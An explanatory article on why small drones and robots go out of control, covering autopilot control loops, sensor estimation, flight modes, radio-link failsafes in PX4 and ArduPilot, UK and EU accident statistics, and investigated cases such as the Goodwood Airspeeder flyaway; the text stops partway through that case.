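# Loss of control in small drones and autonomous robots: causes and safeguards

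## What does it mean for a small drone or robot to be out of control?

A small drone or mobile robot is out of control when neither its operator nor its autopilot can predictably direct its motion. A drone in this state may drift off with the wind, spin and drop, or fly steadily to the wrong place. If it stays in the air and leaves the area where its operator meant it to fly, the event is called a flyaway. A ground robot may keep rolling after a stop command or halt where standing still is dangerous. "Small" here means roughly what a few people can lift, from pocket-sized camera drones to survey aircraft of about 15 kg. Most causes are mundane, such as a dropped radio link, a wrong compass heading, a folding arm that comes loose, or a file that somebody forgot to send to the aircraft.

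These faults disrupt different steps in turning a command into motion, so following one command from start to finish helps distinguish them.

### From the stick to the propellers

A multirotor, the common kind of drone, is lifted by four or more upward-facing propellers. When the operator pushes a stick forward on a hand-held transmitter, the transmitter sends the stick's position by radio to a receiver on the drone. The receiver passes it to the flight controller, a small onboard computer that runs the autopilot software. The autopilot calculates how much thrust each propeller should give and signals each motor's electronic speed controller, a circuit that sets how much battery power the motor gets. The motors speed up or slow down, and the drone moves.

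PX4's *Basic Concepts*, the beginner's guide to a widely used open-source autopilot, describes a second way to control a drone, through a ground station. This is a laptop or tablet that exchanges data with the drone over a two-way radio. An operator can use it to fly the drone with a joystick, or can draw a route on its map and upload the route as a mission. The flight controller stores the mission, and the autopilot then generates the commands that would otherwise come from the manual controller's sticks. PX4 does not need a manual controller for this kind of flight.

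When the radio link breaks, a drone on a mission still has a source of commands on board, but a hand-flown drone has only the last command it received. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the hand-flown drone keeps following that last stick position until a timer runs out and the autopilot declares the link lost.

Inside the autopilot the command passes through four nested control loops, which PX4's *Controller Diagrams* set out. Suppose the drone should hover over a point and a gust carries it two metres to the east. The outermost loop compares the target position with the estimated one and asks for a velocity in proportion to the gap:

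velocity command = gain × (target position − estimated position)

up to a fixed maximum. The next loop compares that velocity with the estimated velocity and asks for an acceleration. A multirotor cannot simply accelerate sideways, because its propellers push only along its own vertical axis, so the software converts the acceleration into a tilt and a total thrust. An attitude loop compares the wanted tilt with the estimated tilt and asks for a rate of rotation. The innermost loop compares that rate with the gyroscope reading and asks for a turning force, which the software divides among the motors. The drone leans west and slides back.

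The inner loops can work without the outermost one, and PX4 bypasses it in some flight modes. A drone can therefore stay level without position information, but it cannot hold a position without controlling its tilt. Each loop relies on an estimate of what the drone is doing, and that estimate may be wrong.

### From the sensors back to the autopilot

The estimate comes from a few cheap sensors. Gyroscopes and accelerometers, together called inertial sensors, measure rotation and acceleration. A magnetic compass gives the heading, a barometer gives height from air pressure, and a satellite receiver (GPS or a similar system) gives position and speed. A program called the state estimator combines their readings into a continuously updated estimate of position, speed, heading and tilt.

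Inertial sensors are fast but cannot do the job alone. To get position from acceleration, the software has to sum the readings twice, and small errors pile up. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² grows to 5 metres after ten seconds and 180 metres after a minute. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from the other large open-source autopilot project, puts the useful life of an inertial-only estimate at a few seconds. So the estimator predicts from the inertial data and then corrects the prediction whenever another sensor reports:

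new estimate = prediction + weight × (measurement − prediction)

The weight is large if the software rates the measurement as more trustworthy than the prediction, and small if it does not.

The estimator in PX4 needs inertial data at least 100 times a second, a source of heading and a source of height before it will start. With only these, it can estimate tilt, heading, height and vertical speed. To estimate horizontal position, it also needs another input, usually a satellite fix that has passed quality checks for ten seconds. These checks include having at least six satellites and an expected horizontal error under 3 metres.

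With its default single estimator, the PX4 software can cope with a sensor that stops sending data. It has much less protection against a sensor that keeps sending wrong numbers, because the control loops downstream act on whatever estimate they receive. For example, the autopilot computes its position error in terms of north and east, but the drone can only tilt forward, back, left or right, so the autopilot uses the compass heading to convert between the two. If the heading is wrong, the drone pushes in the wrong direction even when the position error is correct.

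### Flight modes

A flight mode sets how many of these loops the autopilot runs and how much it leaves to the pilot. Manufacturers offer dozens of modes, but four kinds account for most of the differences that matter when something fails.

| Mode | What happens with the sticks released | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mission | The drone flies its stored route | Inertial sensors, height, heading, satellite position |
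| Position hold | It brakes to a stop and stays there, even in wind | The same, or cameras in place of satellites |
| Attitude mode | It stays level and keeps its height, but drifts | Inertial sensors and barometer |
| Full manual | It stops rotating at most, and may stay tilted, climb or sink | Gyroscopes, or no stabilisation at all |

Flight mode names are confusing because they differ between systems. What the Chinese manufacturer DJI calls attitude mode is "Altitude mode" in PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*. "Manual" is more confusing still. A PX4 pilot who selects it in the ground station gets a mode that still levels the drone when the sticks are released, whereas full manual on some DJI aircraft gives the pilot no help with tilt or height. Sources largely agree on the need for a compass, which ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* lists as a requirement for good position control.

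Drones also change flight mode without a command from the pilot. According to DJI's manual for its Matrice 4 series (2025), the aircraft switches to attitude mode when its vision cameras are unavailable or disabled and either the satellite signal is weak or something disturbs the compass. The older Matrice 600 Pro switched if it lost either satellite or compass data, according to *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), an accident report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). A hand-flown PX4 drone that loses its position estimate switches to a mode that holds height. If it loses its height estimate too, it switches to a mode that only keeps it level.

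It is reasonable engineering for the autopilot to drop the control loop that no longer has good data and keep the ones that do, but the pilot suddenly has to start countering the wind. The automatic flight home stops working at the same time, because it depends on the same position and heading data as the hover.

### What counts as loss of control

Aviation had a definition long before small drones were common. Belcastro, Newman and colleagues, in *Hazards Identification and Analysis for Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (2017), a study led from NASA's Langley Research Center, applied it to drones of up to 55 lb (25 kg) and found loss of control in 38 of the 100 mishaps they examined. They define it as motion with these features:

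- it lies outside the normal operating flight envelope, the range of speeds, tilts and so on for which the aircraft is built;
- the pilot's inputs do not predictably alter it;
- it shows nonlinear effects, such as an outsized response to a small change, or swings that persist or grow;
- it is likely to lead to fast rotation and large displacements;
- the aircraft cannot maintain heading, height and wings-level flight.

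Most of that definition describes an aeroplane in a spin. The study also counts as loss of control a flight path outside acceptable tolerances that neither pilot nor autopilot can predictably correct. This broader clause matters more for drones because it covers one that is flying level but has strayed off course toward the next town.

Belcastro and colleagues also note that loss of control "need not be unrecoverable", though it may become so if nobody acts. They record lost link, the failure of the radio connection that carries commands, under a separate heading. This separation makes sense because a drone that loses its link, flies home and lands has behaved predictably, and its autopilot was in control throughout.

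In debates on advanced AI, the same phrase refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the safety report's use of the phrase this way. The drone and robot cases, by contrast, are mostly plain faults.

For small drones it is useful to separate four outcomes, because the remedy for one can be useless or harmful in another.

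A drone can fly stably without following commands. At Wallsend in north-east England in December 2019, a survey drone held its height and stayed level, but it drifted downwind and did not respond to repeated commands to return home, even though its radio link was intact. It is debatable whether the drone met the definition from the start, because the AAIB concluded that it would have responded to the sticks, which neither the pilot nor the observer used. Within about ten seconds the drone was out of sight behind trees, and after that a safe landing was unlikely whatever the pilot did.

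A drone can also follow its commands but fly in the wrong place. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), citing the federal investigation, reports that a 2024 holiday show in Orlando, Florida, began with its whole flight area 59 feet (18 metres) out of place and closer to the spectators. This kind of error is hard to detect from inside the control loops because a drone that exactly follows a misplaced route has no position error to correct.

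Instability is the outcome closest to the traditional aviation sense of loss of control. On 1 June 2026, a police drone over West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, began to spin and fell about 380 feet into a residential street after one of its folding motor arms gave way, according to UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026). The pilot had already turned the drone for home in response to a warning, but alerts for a propulsion fault and a forced landing came only nine seconds after that warning.

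Finally, a drone's motors can lose power, either because the battery is dead or because someone has used the kill switch to cut them off. Even if the estimate is accurate and the commands are correct, the propellers stop and, in the words of the PX4 manual, "the vehicle will start to fall!"

### Why a flying drone has no harmless "off"

Most machines can be switched off when something goes wrong, but switching off a multirotor in the air makes it fall, which turns any of the other three outcomes into the fourth. Its propellers supply both lift and steering. It has no wings to glide on, and its small fixed propellers cannot give the slow unpowered descent that a helicopter's large rotor allows. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 380 feet takes about five seconds and ends at about 170 km/h. Air resistance lowers that speed, but even a 6-metre fall could be dangerous. According to a calculation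 in the AAIB report, a blunt object of more than 2 kg falling that far could kill a person in a hard hat.

Designers make it hard to stop a drone's motors in flight by accident. DJI provides a stick combination that can stop the motors in flight once the flight controller has detected a critical error, but DJI warns that the aircraft will crash. On a PX4 drone, the ordinary switch for stopping the motors doesn't work during flight in position hold or the automatic modes. The kill switch does work, but the motors restart if the operator switches it back within five seconds.

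A wheeled robot is much easier to stop safely than a multirotor in the air, which cannot safely cut its motors. If a wheeled robot loses motor power on level ground, it rolls to a halt and stays there, so an emergency stop (the ground equivalent of a kill switch) can usually just remove the power. Engineers call standing still the robot's safe state, the condition a machine should fall into when it fails. Slopes, roads and railway crossings complicate this.

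### The basic safeguards

Switching off is a last resort, so drones also have milder responses. A failsafe is what the vehicle is programmed to do on its own when it detects a given fault. The PX4 manual lists the options from least to most severe: do nothing, warn, hover, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. By default, most failsafes start with a short hover, which gives the operator time to notice and take over. If two failsafes trigger together, the autopilot takes the more severe action.

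Return-to-home is the failsafe that flies the drone back to its recorded take-off point and lands it. A geofence is a programmed boundary that triggers an automatic response when the vehicle reaches it. In PX4, the simplest geofence is a cylinder around the take-off point, and the response starts only after the drone has crossed the boundary. Flight termination means ending the flight at once, usually by cutting the motors, with or without a parachute. PX4 ships with automatic termination disabled because it is dangerous.

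These safeguards depend on the same systems they are meant to protect. Return-to-home needs a valid position, a correct heading and working motors, so it can rescue an otherwise healthy drone whose radio has failed, but it could not help at Wallsend, where the heading was wrong. A geofence is only as accurate as the position estimate it uses. For a drone that is already spinning, the only safeguard left is termination, which does little more than determine when the drone falls unless it has a parachute.

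## How often does it happen, and how much harm does it do?

Nobody knows how often small drones go out of control per hour of flight. Accident investigators and regulators count reported events, and in most of their counts loss of control is the most common type or close to it. Few injuries are recorded, and even fewer deaths. These counts are less reliable than they look, because nobody knows how many events go unreported and a large share of the reported ones remain unexplained.

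### Older counts

Belcastro and colleagues found loss of control in 38 of 100 mishaps and also assigned each mishap one primary cause. They started from a database of 396 military and civilian cases built from government accident reports and press coverage. They kept only civilian aircraft of up to 55 lb and excluded three questionable reports and a suspected duplicate.

| Primary cause | Mishaps out of 100 |
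|---|---|
| Flight controls | 15 |
| Flight crew | 14 |
| Propulsion | 9 |
| Lost link | 8 |
| Software | 6 |
| Sensors | 2 |
| Remote control | 2 |
| Wind shear | 2 |
| Other | 10 |
| Undetermined | 32 |

The table lists initial causes, so it has no separate row for loss of control, which can result from a failed motor, a software error or a pilot's mistake.

The team could not name a cause in almost a third of the cases. They plotted the combinations of conditions that preceded the mishaps to find the most dangerous one, but the biggest cluster was "none / unknown" on all three axes. They suspect that 38 is too low for the same reason. The sample also reflects when it was collected, with 34 of the 100 flights made for research and development and only 35 of the aircraft known to be multirotors.

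British figures from the following years support the same conclusion. The AAIB counted 16 loss-of-control events with a single type of drone in 20 months, and in a survey for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, 26% of owners had lost a drone. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Drones "now account for a quarter of all UK aviation accident reports"*, the AAIB investigated 191 drone incidents in 2021. The main cause of accidents was loss of control, in which the drone usually stopped responding or moved erratically without being commanded to. The survey figure is a share of owners, so it doesn't give the risk per flight, and it may include drones that were still under control when they were lost, for example in a lake.

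### The newest figures

The CAA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026) lists 39 accidents and serious incidents involving drones in 2025. Loss of control in flight contributed to 17 of them (44%), more than any other type of event. Failure of a system or component came next, at 35%. The yearly total has dropped from 130 in 2021 to 89 in 2023 and 60 in 2024, while the number of registered flyers and operators rose by about a third in the latest year, to around 950,000. Better drones or less reporting could explain the drop, and the CAA does not say which it thinks is responsible.

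The best source for descriptions of individual events is a list that the AAIB publishes every two months. It covers "record-only" investigations, which the AAIB logs largely on the operator's word without a full inquiry, and it carries a warning that its accuracy cannot be assured. The nine lists published from March 2025 (AAIB, 2025) to July 2026 (AAIB, 2026) cover December 2024 to May 2026 and contain 41 entries on drones and model aircraft, grouped as follows.

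| What the operator described | Entries |
|---|---|
| Stopped responding, moved against commands, or flew off and was lost | 15 |
| Fell, stalled or broke up in the air | 9 |
| Hit a tree, cable, building or other obstacle | 14 |
| Something else | 3 |

The entries are sorted by their wording, and a few could fit another category. For example, AAIB investigators recorded that at a London drone-show rehearsal, 17 of 700 drones missed the start command and 16 then collided. This case is under "something else" because the drones flew their routes, but late. On the strict count, 15 of 41 aircraft (37%) were unresponsive or lost. Including those that fell, stalled or broke up raises the total to 24 of 41 (59%). Each list has few entries, and the proportion varies between lists. Four of the eight entries in the earliest list describe an unresponsive or lost aircraft, while neither of the two that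 the AAIB listed for December 2025 and January 2026 does.

Eight of the 15 entries from the AAIB list for February and March 2025 give no explanation. Four mention a lost radio link, two a problem with an electronic speed controller and one a satellite-positioning warning. Six of the aircraft did not come back, including a drone of under 250 g that flew away during a survey flight over a built-up area in Bournemouth.

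Some of the others came down close to people. The AAIB reports that one landed on the roof of a house in Gainsborough. It also reports that a survey drone at North Thoresby, near Grimsby, began "barrelling forward", did not respond to the control sticks or a command to return, then fell and hit a van. The AAIB list for early 2026 includes a model aircraft in Dewsbury that left its club field and hit a pallet of goods next door. The AAIB mentions no injuries in any of the 15 entries.

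These lists are getting shorter. Dronedesk's *AAIB record-only UAS investigation analysis*, a software company's compilation, covers 415 incidents in 39 lists since July 2019, an average of between 10 and 11 per list. The nine recent lists average fewer than five. This decline matches the one in the CAA's totals and has the same two possible explanations.

The European Union's numbers are lower still. It had 12 accidents and serious incidents involving drones and model aircraft in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA publishes new data on serious drone accidents and incidents for 2023*, which draws on the annual review of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Britain alone had 89 that year. Most of the gap must come from differences in what each authority collects and how it classifies it, because British drones are very unlikely to be seven times as dangerous as those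 of the whole EU.

### Why there is no rate per flight hour

The CAA gives no flying hours for drones, so its data can't be used to calculate their accident rate per hour flown. It does have hours for general aviation, which is mostly light aircraft with people on board. Owners reported about 636,000 hours for 2025, and with 158 accidents and serious incidents the rate came to 24 per 100,000 hours.

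It does give the number of registered operators, about 330,000, but that is little help without knowing how much they flew. The average operator could plausibly have flown one hour in 2025, or 20. The 39 recorded events work out at roughly 12 per 100,000 hours if the average was one hour, which is half the general aviation rate, and roughly 0.6 if it was 20, which is a fortieth of that rate.

The number of events is just as uncertain, partly because definitions differ. The CAA uses the international definition of an accident, which includes an aircraft that is missing or badly damaged, so a drone that flies away and is never found counts as an accident even if it landed in an empty field. Belcastro and colleagues used an American definition that ignores damage to a small drone, and only 4 of their 100 mishaps counted as accidents under it. The CAA also notes that deaths of people outside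 the aircraft, the only kind a small drone can cause, are not always reportable to it, because Britain's workplace safety regulator handles some of them.

In the United States, even finding someone to report an incident to is difficult. For *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (2026), Grispos, Doctor and colleagues held a focus group with 14 drone and counter-drone specialists from industry and government. The participants complained that the country has no central database of drone incidents, no single agency to contact and no agreed way to file a report. The group met mainly to discuss terrorist use of drones, and the paper relies on handwritten notes, so it is better evidence of gaps in the reporting system than of how many accidents go unreported.

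Even a reported accident may stay unexplained if nobody finds the aircraft. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025), a bulletin from a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, describes a model jet whose motors cut out in mid-roll. It glided upside down over some trees and came to rest on the far side of a motorway. The owner recovered it and found that a poor solder joint had failed, leaving a wire loose in a battery connector. If the jet had come down in a lake and been lost, the accident would have looked like a radio failure or a pilot's mistake.

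CHIRP's *DJI Mini 5 Flyaway* describes a pilot who lost a drone near the Angel of the North, a large steel sculpture in north-east England. The connection failed and the drone never reappeared. The manufacturer examined the flight data but could not say whether the pilot or the aircraft was at fault. The data covered many quantities at intervals of milliseconds, but the last line of the file is a record that the aircraft was no longer connected to the controller, so there is no data on what the drone did next.

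CHIRP's advisory board could only suggest possible explanations. The sculpture's metal wings may have blocked the signal. The drone was a recent model and might have had a fault that a software update would later correct. If it took off before it had a satellite fix, return-to-home may not have worked properly. The pilot believed that the drone had probably landed safely somewhere as its battery ran down. The file contains no evidence for or against this.

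Recovering the aircraft does not guarantee that the cause will be found either. On 30 November 2024, a DJI Avata 2 was returning to its operator at Prince George's Playing Fields in Surrey with a low battery. According to the AAIB (2025), the operator said that the drone pitched up steeply, failed to recover and bounced off the grass. It then stopped responding and accelerated forwards and upwards. It cleared a road and a fence, crossed a football pitch during a match and flew into a spectator stand without hitting anyone. The operator returned it under warranty and the manufacturer agreed to replace it, but the public account does not give a cause.

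A replacement resolves the problem for the customer but does little for anyone else flying the same model. Some drones encrypt their most detailed logs in a form that only the manufacturer can read, so an outside investigator depends on the company for both the data and its interpretation. Many $50 drones record no flight data, according to participants in a focus group held by Grispos and colleagues.

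### How hard a falling drone hits

The energy of a falling object depends on its mass and the height of the fall:

E = mgh

where m is the mass in kilograms, g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the height in metres. A 5 kg drone that falls 3 metres arrives with 5 × 9.81 × 3, or about 147 joules, and the AAIB regards such a fall as potentially fatal. Its Wallsend example, 2 kg falling 6 metres, comes to about 118 joules.

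European product rules use a lower figure for light drones intended to fly near people. A drone can qualify for class C1 if it transmits less than 80 joules to a person's head when it strikes at terminal velocity, the steady falling speed at which air resistance balances weight. A simpler way to qualify is to keep the drone under 900 g. The 80-joule limit is not directly comparable with the AAIB's examples because it counts only the energy that reaches the head. The AAIB's 147 joules is the drone's total energy at impact, and a drone that crumples or glances off transfers only part of that.

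Still, 80 joules is a useful mark for comparing sizes. Ignoring air resistance, these are the falls that give a drone that much energy:

| Mass | Height of fall for 80 joules |
|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 33 m |
| 0.9 kg | 9 m |
| 2 kg | 4 m |
| 5 kg | 1.6 m |
| 15 kg | 0.5 m |

For the 95 kg aircraft that flew away at Goodwood, in southern England, in 2019, the height would be about 9 centimetres.

Air resistance helps light drones much more than heavy ones. At terminal velocity a falling drone has the energy

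E = m²g / (ρCA)

where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), C is the drag coefficient, which describes how much the shape resists the air, and A is the area facing the flow. The mass enters squared. A 0.25 kg drone with an area of 0.02 m² and a drag coefficient of 1 levels off at about 25 joules, however high it starts. A 4 kg drone with an area of 0.1 m² levels off near 1,300. The areas here are guesses at typical shapes, but no plausible area would close a gap of that size. If the 4 kg drone fell 116 metres, the height of the West Bridgford fall, it would hit with roughly 1,250 joules.

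Forward speed also adds energy, equal to half the mass times the speed squared. An 8 kg model aircraft in level flight at 20 m/s carries 1,600 joules. A heavy drone that flies away under power can therefore be as dangerous at head height as one that falls.

Some injuries do not depend on impact energy. CHIRP describes an accident at the Nottingham carnival in August 2024, when a child who was with the pilot commanded a DJI Mini 2 to land while the pilot was talking to someone. The drone cut the forehead of another child, who was sitting on someone's shoulders. A drone of that weight descending at 3 m/s carries about 1 joule. A spinning propeller is more likely than the impact to have caused the cut, and an energy limit would not have helped.

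### Who has been hurt

Belcastro and colleagues recorded two fatal accidents. Both involved remotely controlled helicopters weighing between 4.4 and 20 lb (2 to 9 kg), flown for personal use, which struck people directly. The team attributed one to the flight crew and could not determine the cause of the other. In the two non-fatal accidents, multirotors weighing up to 4.4 lb injured people after hitting the ground or an obstacle. The flight crew was the primary cause of both.

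The official reviews list few more recent deaths. Unmanned Airspace, citing EASA's figures, reports that an 8 kg model aircraft killed another pilot at a model flying club in the EU in 2023. A 31 kg model sailplane also left its path while under tow and seriously injured someone. EASA recorded no fatal drone accidents in 2024 and, according to Unmanned Airspace, no serious injuries.

The CAA counts an injury as "serious" in these statistics only if it keeps someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, damages an internal organ, or involves a fracture, a severe laceration or an extensive burn. A simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose does not count, and neither would the cut at Nottingham as CHIRP describes it. Lesser injuries appear mainly in individual reports, if anywhere.

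Some of those reports describe drones that were under control until the last moment. The one injury in the nine AAIB lists happened at Sheerness, Kent, in August 2025. According to the AAIB, a police drone taking off during an emergency struck a cable the pilot had not spotted, then hit a bystander. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reports that the bystander was a child with serious hand injuries, and criticises the AAIB for treating the case as record-only. The criticism is partly justified, because the AAIB's brief entry does not establish whether the propellers or the impact caused the injuries.

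Other accidents began with a loss of control. According to the AAIB, a drone filming inside a building in Northumberland in June 2024 lost its satellite position, drifted off course, hit a wall and fell onto a film extra. In December 2024, a drone from the misplaced Orlando show injured a spectator.

Most drones that come down unplanned miss people because people cover very little of the ground. A drone 60 cm across that falls straight down at a random spot would hit anyone standing within about 60 cm of its centre, an area of roughly 1.1 m². In a town with 500 people outdoors per square kilometre, about one fall in 1,800 would hit someone. With one spectator per square metre, as in a busy stand, almost every fall would. Injury counts are low largely because of where drones usually fly, so they would be a poor guide to the risk over a crowd.

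## What does a drone do when its radio link fails?

A drone that loses its radio link can only do what it was already programmed to do. Usually it waits a moment, then flies home or lands. In most serious cases, the drone had no sensible response programmed, or its response depended on something else that was also unavailable.

### How the link breaks

The simplest cause is distance. In open air, the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance:

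received power ∝ transmitted power / distance²

A transmitter running at a hundredth of its usual power therefore reaches about a tenth as far.

Obstacles shorten the range further. In January 2018 a drone drifted in high wind over a five-storey building in Brixton, south London, and lost contact with its ground unit. The AAIB concluded that the drone had probably lost its radio line of sight. Interference is harder to foresee, because many drones share their frequencies with other equipment. A nearby transmitter can drown out the operator's signal, whether by accident or through deliberate jamming.

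The radio on the drone can also lose power. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* describes a dead receiver, or a broken wire between the receiver and autopilot, as unlikely. But in CHIRP's account of the model jet, the bad solder joint that stopped the motors also shut down the radio, so the owner could no longer control it.

A radio link sometimes fails because of another fault. On 18 July 2025, a police drone crashed in Taylor, Michigan, during the response to a parental kidnapping. Nobody was hurt. The police blamed a loss of communication with the pilot and a failure to reconnect after 120 seconds, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Taylor police drone crashes, department says online video is fake*. The manufacturer, BRINC, traced the crash to a rare communication failure between the battery and the drone. If BRINC is right, a better radio would probably not have prevented the crash. It is unclear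 what the drone did during the 120 seconds, or how the battery fault led to the loss of the link. BRINC replaced the department's batteries, and its drones now carry parachutes, which this one lacked.

### How the autopilot detects the loss

Radio messages arrive with small gaps between them even when the link is healthy, so the autopilot waits for a set time after the last message before it treats the link as lost. A hand-flown drone that is still following its last stick position at 15 m/s travels 15 metres during a one-second timeout and 75 metres during a five-second one.

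A timeout that is too short causes false alarms. In *PX4 Sync / Q&A* (2024), a forum thread, a user who sent joystick commands over Wi-Fi complained that "manual control lost" errors were triggering the failsafe mid-flight. Another user suggested lengthening the timeout to one second, but only for someone who does not fly in Stabilized or Acro mode, where the pilot controls tilt or rotation directly. That exception is sensible because in Acro mode a stick held off-centre keeps the drone rotating, and at 180 degrees per second it would be upside down by the time the timeout ended.

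A timeout is useless if the receiver hides the loss. The receiver and the autopilot are separate devices, and some cheap receivers respond to a lost signal by repeating the last stick positions they received. The autopilot then gets a steady stream of normal-looking commands and never starts its failsafe. ArduPilot describes two ways to prevent this:

- The receiver stops sending anything to the autopilot. This is the preferred method.
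- The receiver sends a throttle value lower than the stick can produce. If the lowest normal value is 1,000, for example, the receiver might send 970 when it loses contact, and the owner would set the alarm threshold at 985.

The right setting depends on the aircraft. With some older versions of ArduPilot's software for traditional helicopters, the receiver has to hold the last value on the motor control channel when the link fails, or the motor shuts down and the helicopter crashes.

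ArduPilot also warns against setting the receiver to select return-to-home mode when it loses the signal. The drone does turn for home, but the autopilot registers an ordinary mode change instead of a radio failure. The false mode command can then override other failsafes, such as the low-battery failsafe.

A ground station has its own link and timer. It regularly sends a short message called a heartbeat, and ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists a default limit of five seconds without a heartbeat. Even if the owner has switched this failsafe on, it stays inactive until a ground station first connects.

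### What the drone can do next

Each possible response needs certain equipment to be working, and each can make matters worse in the wrong place.

| Response | What it needs | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last command | Motor power and basic stabilisation | Almost anywhere, because the drone may fly on until its battery or fuel runs out |
| Continue the stored mission | Position, heading and height | Where the operator needs to intervene, for example to avoid another aircraft |
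| Hover | Position, heading and height | Where the link stays blocked and the drone uses up the battery it needs to get home |
| Land on the spot | Gyroscopes and accelerometers, a height sensor for a controlled descent, and position to avoid drifting | Over water, traffic or people |
| Return home | A recorded take-off point, position, heading, height and enough battery | Where there are obstacles or a strong headwind on the way, or the take-off point was a boat that has moved |
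| Cut the motors | A working cut-off | Over people, and the fall will probably wreck the drone |

According to the documentation for INAV, another open-source autopilot, its landing mode can work with only gyroscopes, accelerometers and a height sensor. Its return mode needs satellite positioning on any aircraft, plus a compass and barometer on a multirotor. INAV can also be set to do nothing, an option intended for fully automatic flights beyond radio range. The documentation calls this option "highly unsafe" in manual flight.

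Returning home has an advantage when distance or an obstacle caused the link to fail, because flying back towards the operator tends to restore it. Cutting the motors is reasonable over an enclosed empty field but could kill someone over a crowd, so the owner has to choose a response that suits the place as well as the aircraft.

Fixed-wing drones can respond to a lost radio link in two stages. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a short timeout and a long one, each with its own action, so a brief dropout need not trigger the same response as a lasting one.

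### What PX4 and ArduPilot do now

A pilot who regains contact during PX4's initial hover can take over by switching flight mode, but not by moving the sticks. If the link is still down when the hover ends, the autopilot carries out the action the owner selected.

PX4 has a series of fallbacks for a drone that has also lost its position. The drone first tries to return, which requires a valid global position and a recorded home point. Without those, it tries to land, which requires only a position relative to its surroundings or starting point. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends and drifts with the wind. In the version now in development, owners can replace this descent with flight termination, an option intended for drones that carry a parachute.

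A multirotor running ArduPilot is usually set to return home when its radio link fails, or to land if its satellite position is unusable. In the test ArduPilot recommends, the operator removes the propellers, raises the throttle to the middle, switches off the transmitter and checks that the flight mode changes to return or land.

The owner can make exceptions, such as letting the drone finish a stored mission without a link. These exceptions are off by default, according to the announcement *Failsafe updates for radio, GCS, and battery... plus new FS_OPTIONS parameter* (2019), so a drone on an automatic route will leave the route when the radio failsafe triggers unless the owner has enabled that exception.

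When the radio reconnects, a drone running ArduPilot keeps flying home or landing until the pilot retakes control by moving the flight mode switch to another position and back. This is probably the safer design when a weak link keeps cutting in and out, since otherwise the drone might alternate between flying home and obeying the pilot. However, a pilot who has not practised the procedure may think the controls are still dead.

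In Stabilize or Acro mode, losing the link normally stops the motors at once if the throttle is at its minimum. This suits a drone waiting on the ground, but the rule as ArduPilot describes it does not require the drone to have landed, so a pilot who had closed the throttle to descend quickly could lose the motors in the air. A mistyped setting could also surprise an owner, because an invalid number for the radio failsafe makes the drone land, while an invalid number for the ground station failsafe makes it return.

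### When there is no home to return to

On the night of 3 April 2021, a police drone flying over a quarry near Henley-on-Thames, in southern England, during a search had none of the information it needed to return. The pilot had launched the 501 g Parrot Anafi 37 seconds after switching it on. According to the AAIB's *Parrot Anafi USA* (2021), the drone never acquired a satellite fix, so it never recorded its take-off point.

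Mist made the drone's light hard to see, and the pilot could no longer tell which way the drone was facing. Almost four minutes into the flight, the pilot selected return-to-home, but the drone did not come back. The log recorded four more presses of the return control but no manual steering after the first attempt. The link failed two minutes later, and the drone then drifted away on the wind. It turned up undamaged the next day in a playground about 5 km to the north, where it had landed automatically.

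The drone would still have responded to the sticks during those two minutes, and the AAIB thinks the pilot may have been able to fly it back by hand. The pilot had about three hours' flying experience, roughly one of them on this type. The manufacturer said the controlling phone would have displayed alerts about the missing satellite signal. Afterwards the police force updated its in-flight checklist to include confirming that the drone has recorded its home point and, if time permits, trying the return function.

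The drone's response to the lost link also made the outcome worse. PX4's fallbacks would have made it descend soon after the link failed, and it would probably have ended up much closer to the quarry.

Even with a recorded home point, a drone may not return. The AAIB lists two failures on 10 October 2024. A Skydio X10D lost its link during a training flight in Wiltshire and did not carry out its programmed return. It was found damaged in a field about 1,600 metres from the launch point. On the island of St Helena, a DJI Mavic 3 lost its signal at a height of about 100 metres, did not respond to a return command, and was never recovered. If the Mavic's receiver was no longer picking up the controller's signal, the command could not have reached it, and only a return already programmed into the drone could have worked.

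### The Airspeeder at Goodwood

The Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg electric quadcopter that flew away at Goodwood in July 2019, had no return function and no satellite receiver. It was 3 metres long, and the Australian company Alauda Racing had built it as a three-quarter-scale version of a planned racing craft that would carry a pilot. Alauda's staff consisted of a chief executive, one permanent employee and several part-time students.

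The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) reports that the CAA gave permission for the flights on 3 July without having met the company or inspected the aircraft. On a test flight that day, one Airspeeder lost power because of a faulty battery connection and landed hard. The team did not report the accident. They moved the electronic control box from the damaged aircraft into a second one without a detailed inspection and flew it the next day.

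About 200 guests came to watch, most of them on a roof terrace. After 65 seconds in the air, the Airspeeder was climbing into a left turn when it levelled off without a command. The pilot realised that control was gone and told a colleague, who tried to operate the kill switch from a laptop, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed for 4 minutes 12 seconds, at first at about 2,000 feet per minute, and reached roughly 8,000 feet, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick.

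As the battery ran down, the motors slowed and the aircraft began to fall. It flipped upside down 54 seconds into the descent and hit a wheat field at about 80 km/h, 40 metres from occupied houses on the edge of Chichester. The AAIB calculated its energy at impact as 24,800 joules, 310 times the 80-joule mark for light drones. The crash injured nobody, but a stronger wind could have carried the aircraft over the city of about 27,000 people.

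#### Why it climbed

Alauda had programmed the Airspeeder's autopilot to freeze the throttle and level the aircraft using inertial sensors if it lost the pilot's signal. A multirotor needs extra thrust in a banked turn because only part of the thrust points upwards. At a 30-degree bank, it needs about 15% more than in a hover. If the autopilot levels the aircraft without reducing the throttle, all of that thrust points up and the aircraft climbs. The Airspeeder was already climbing when its throttle froze.

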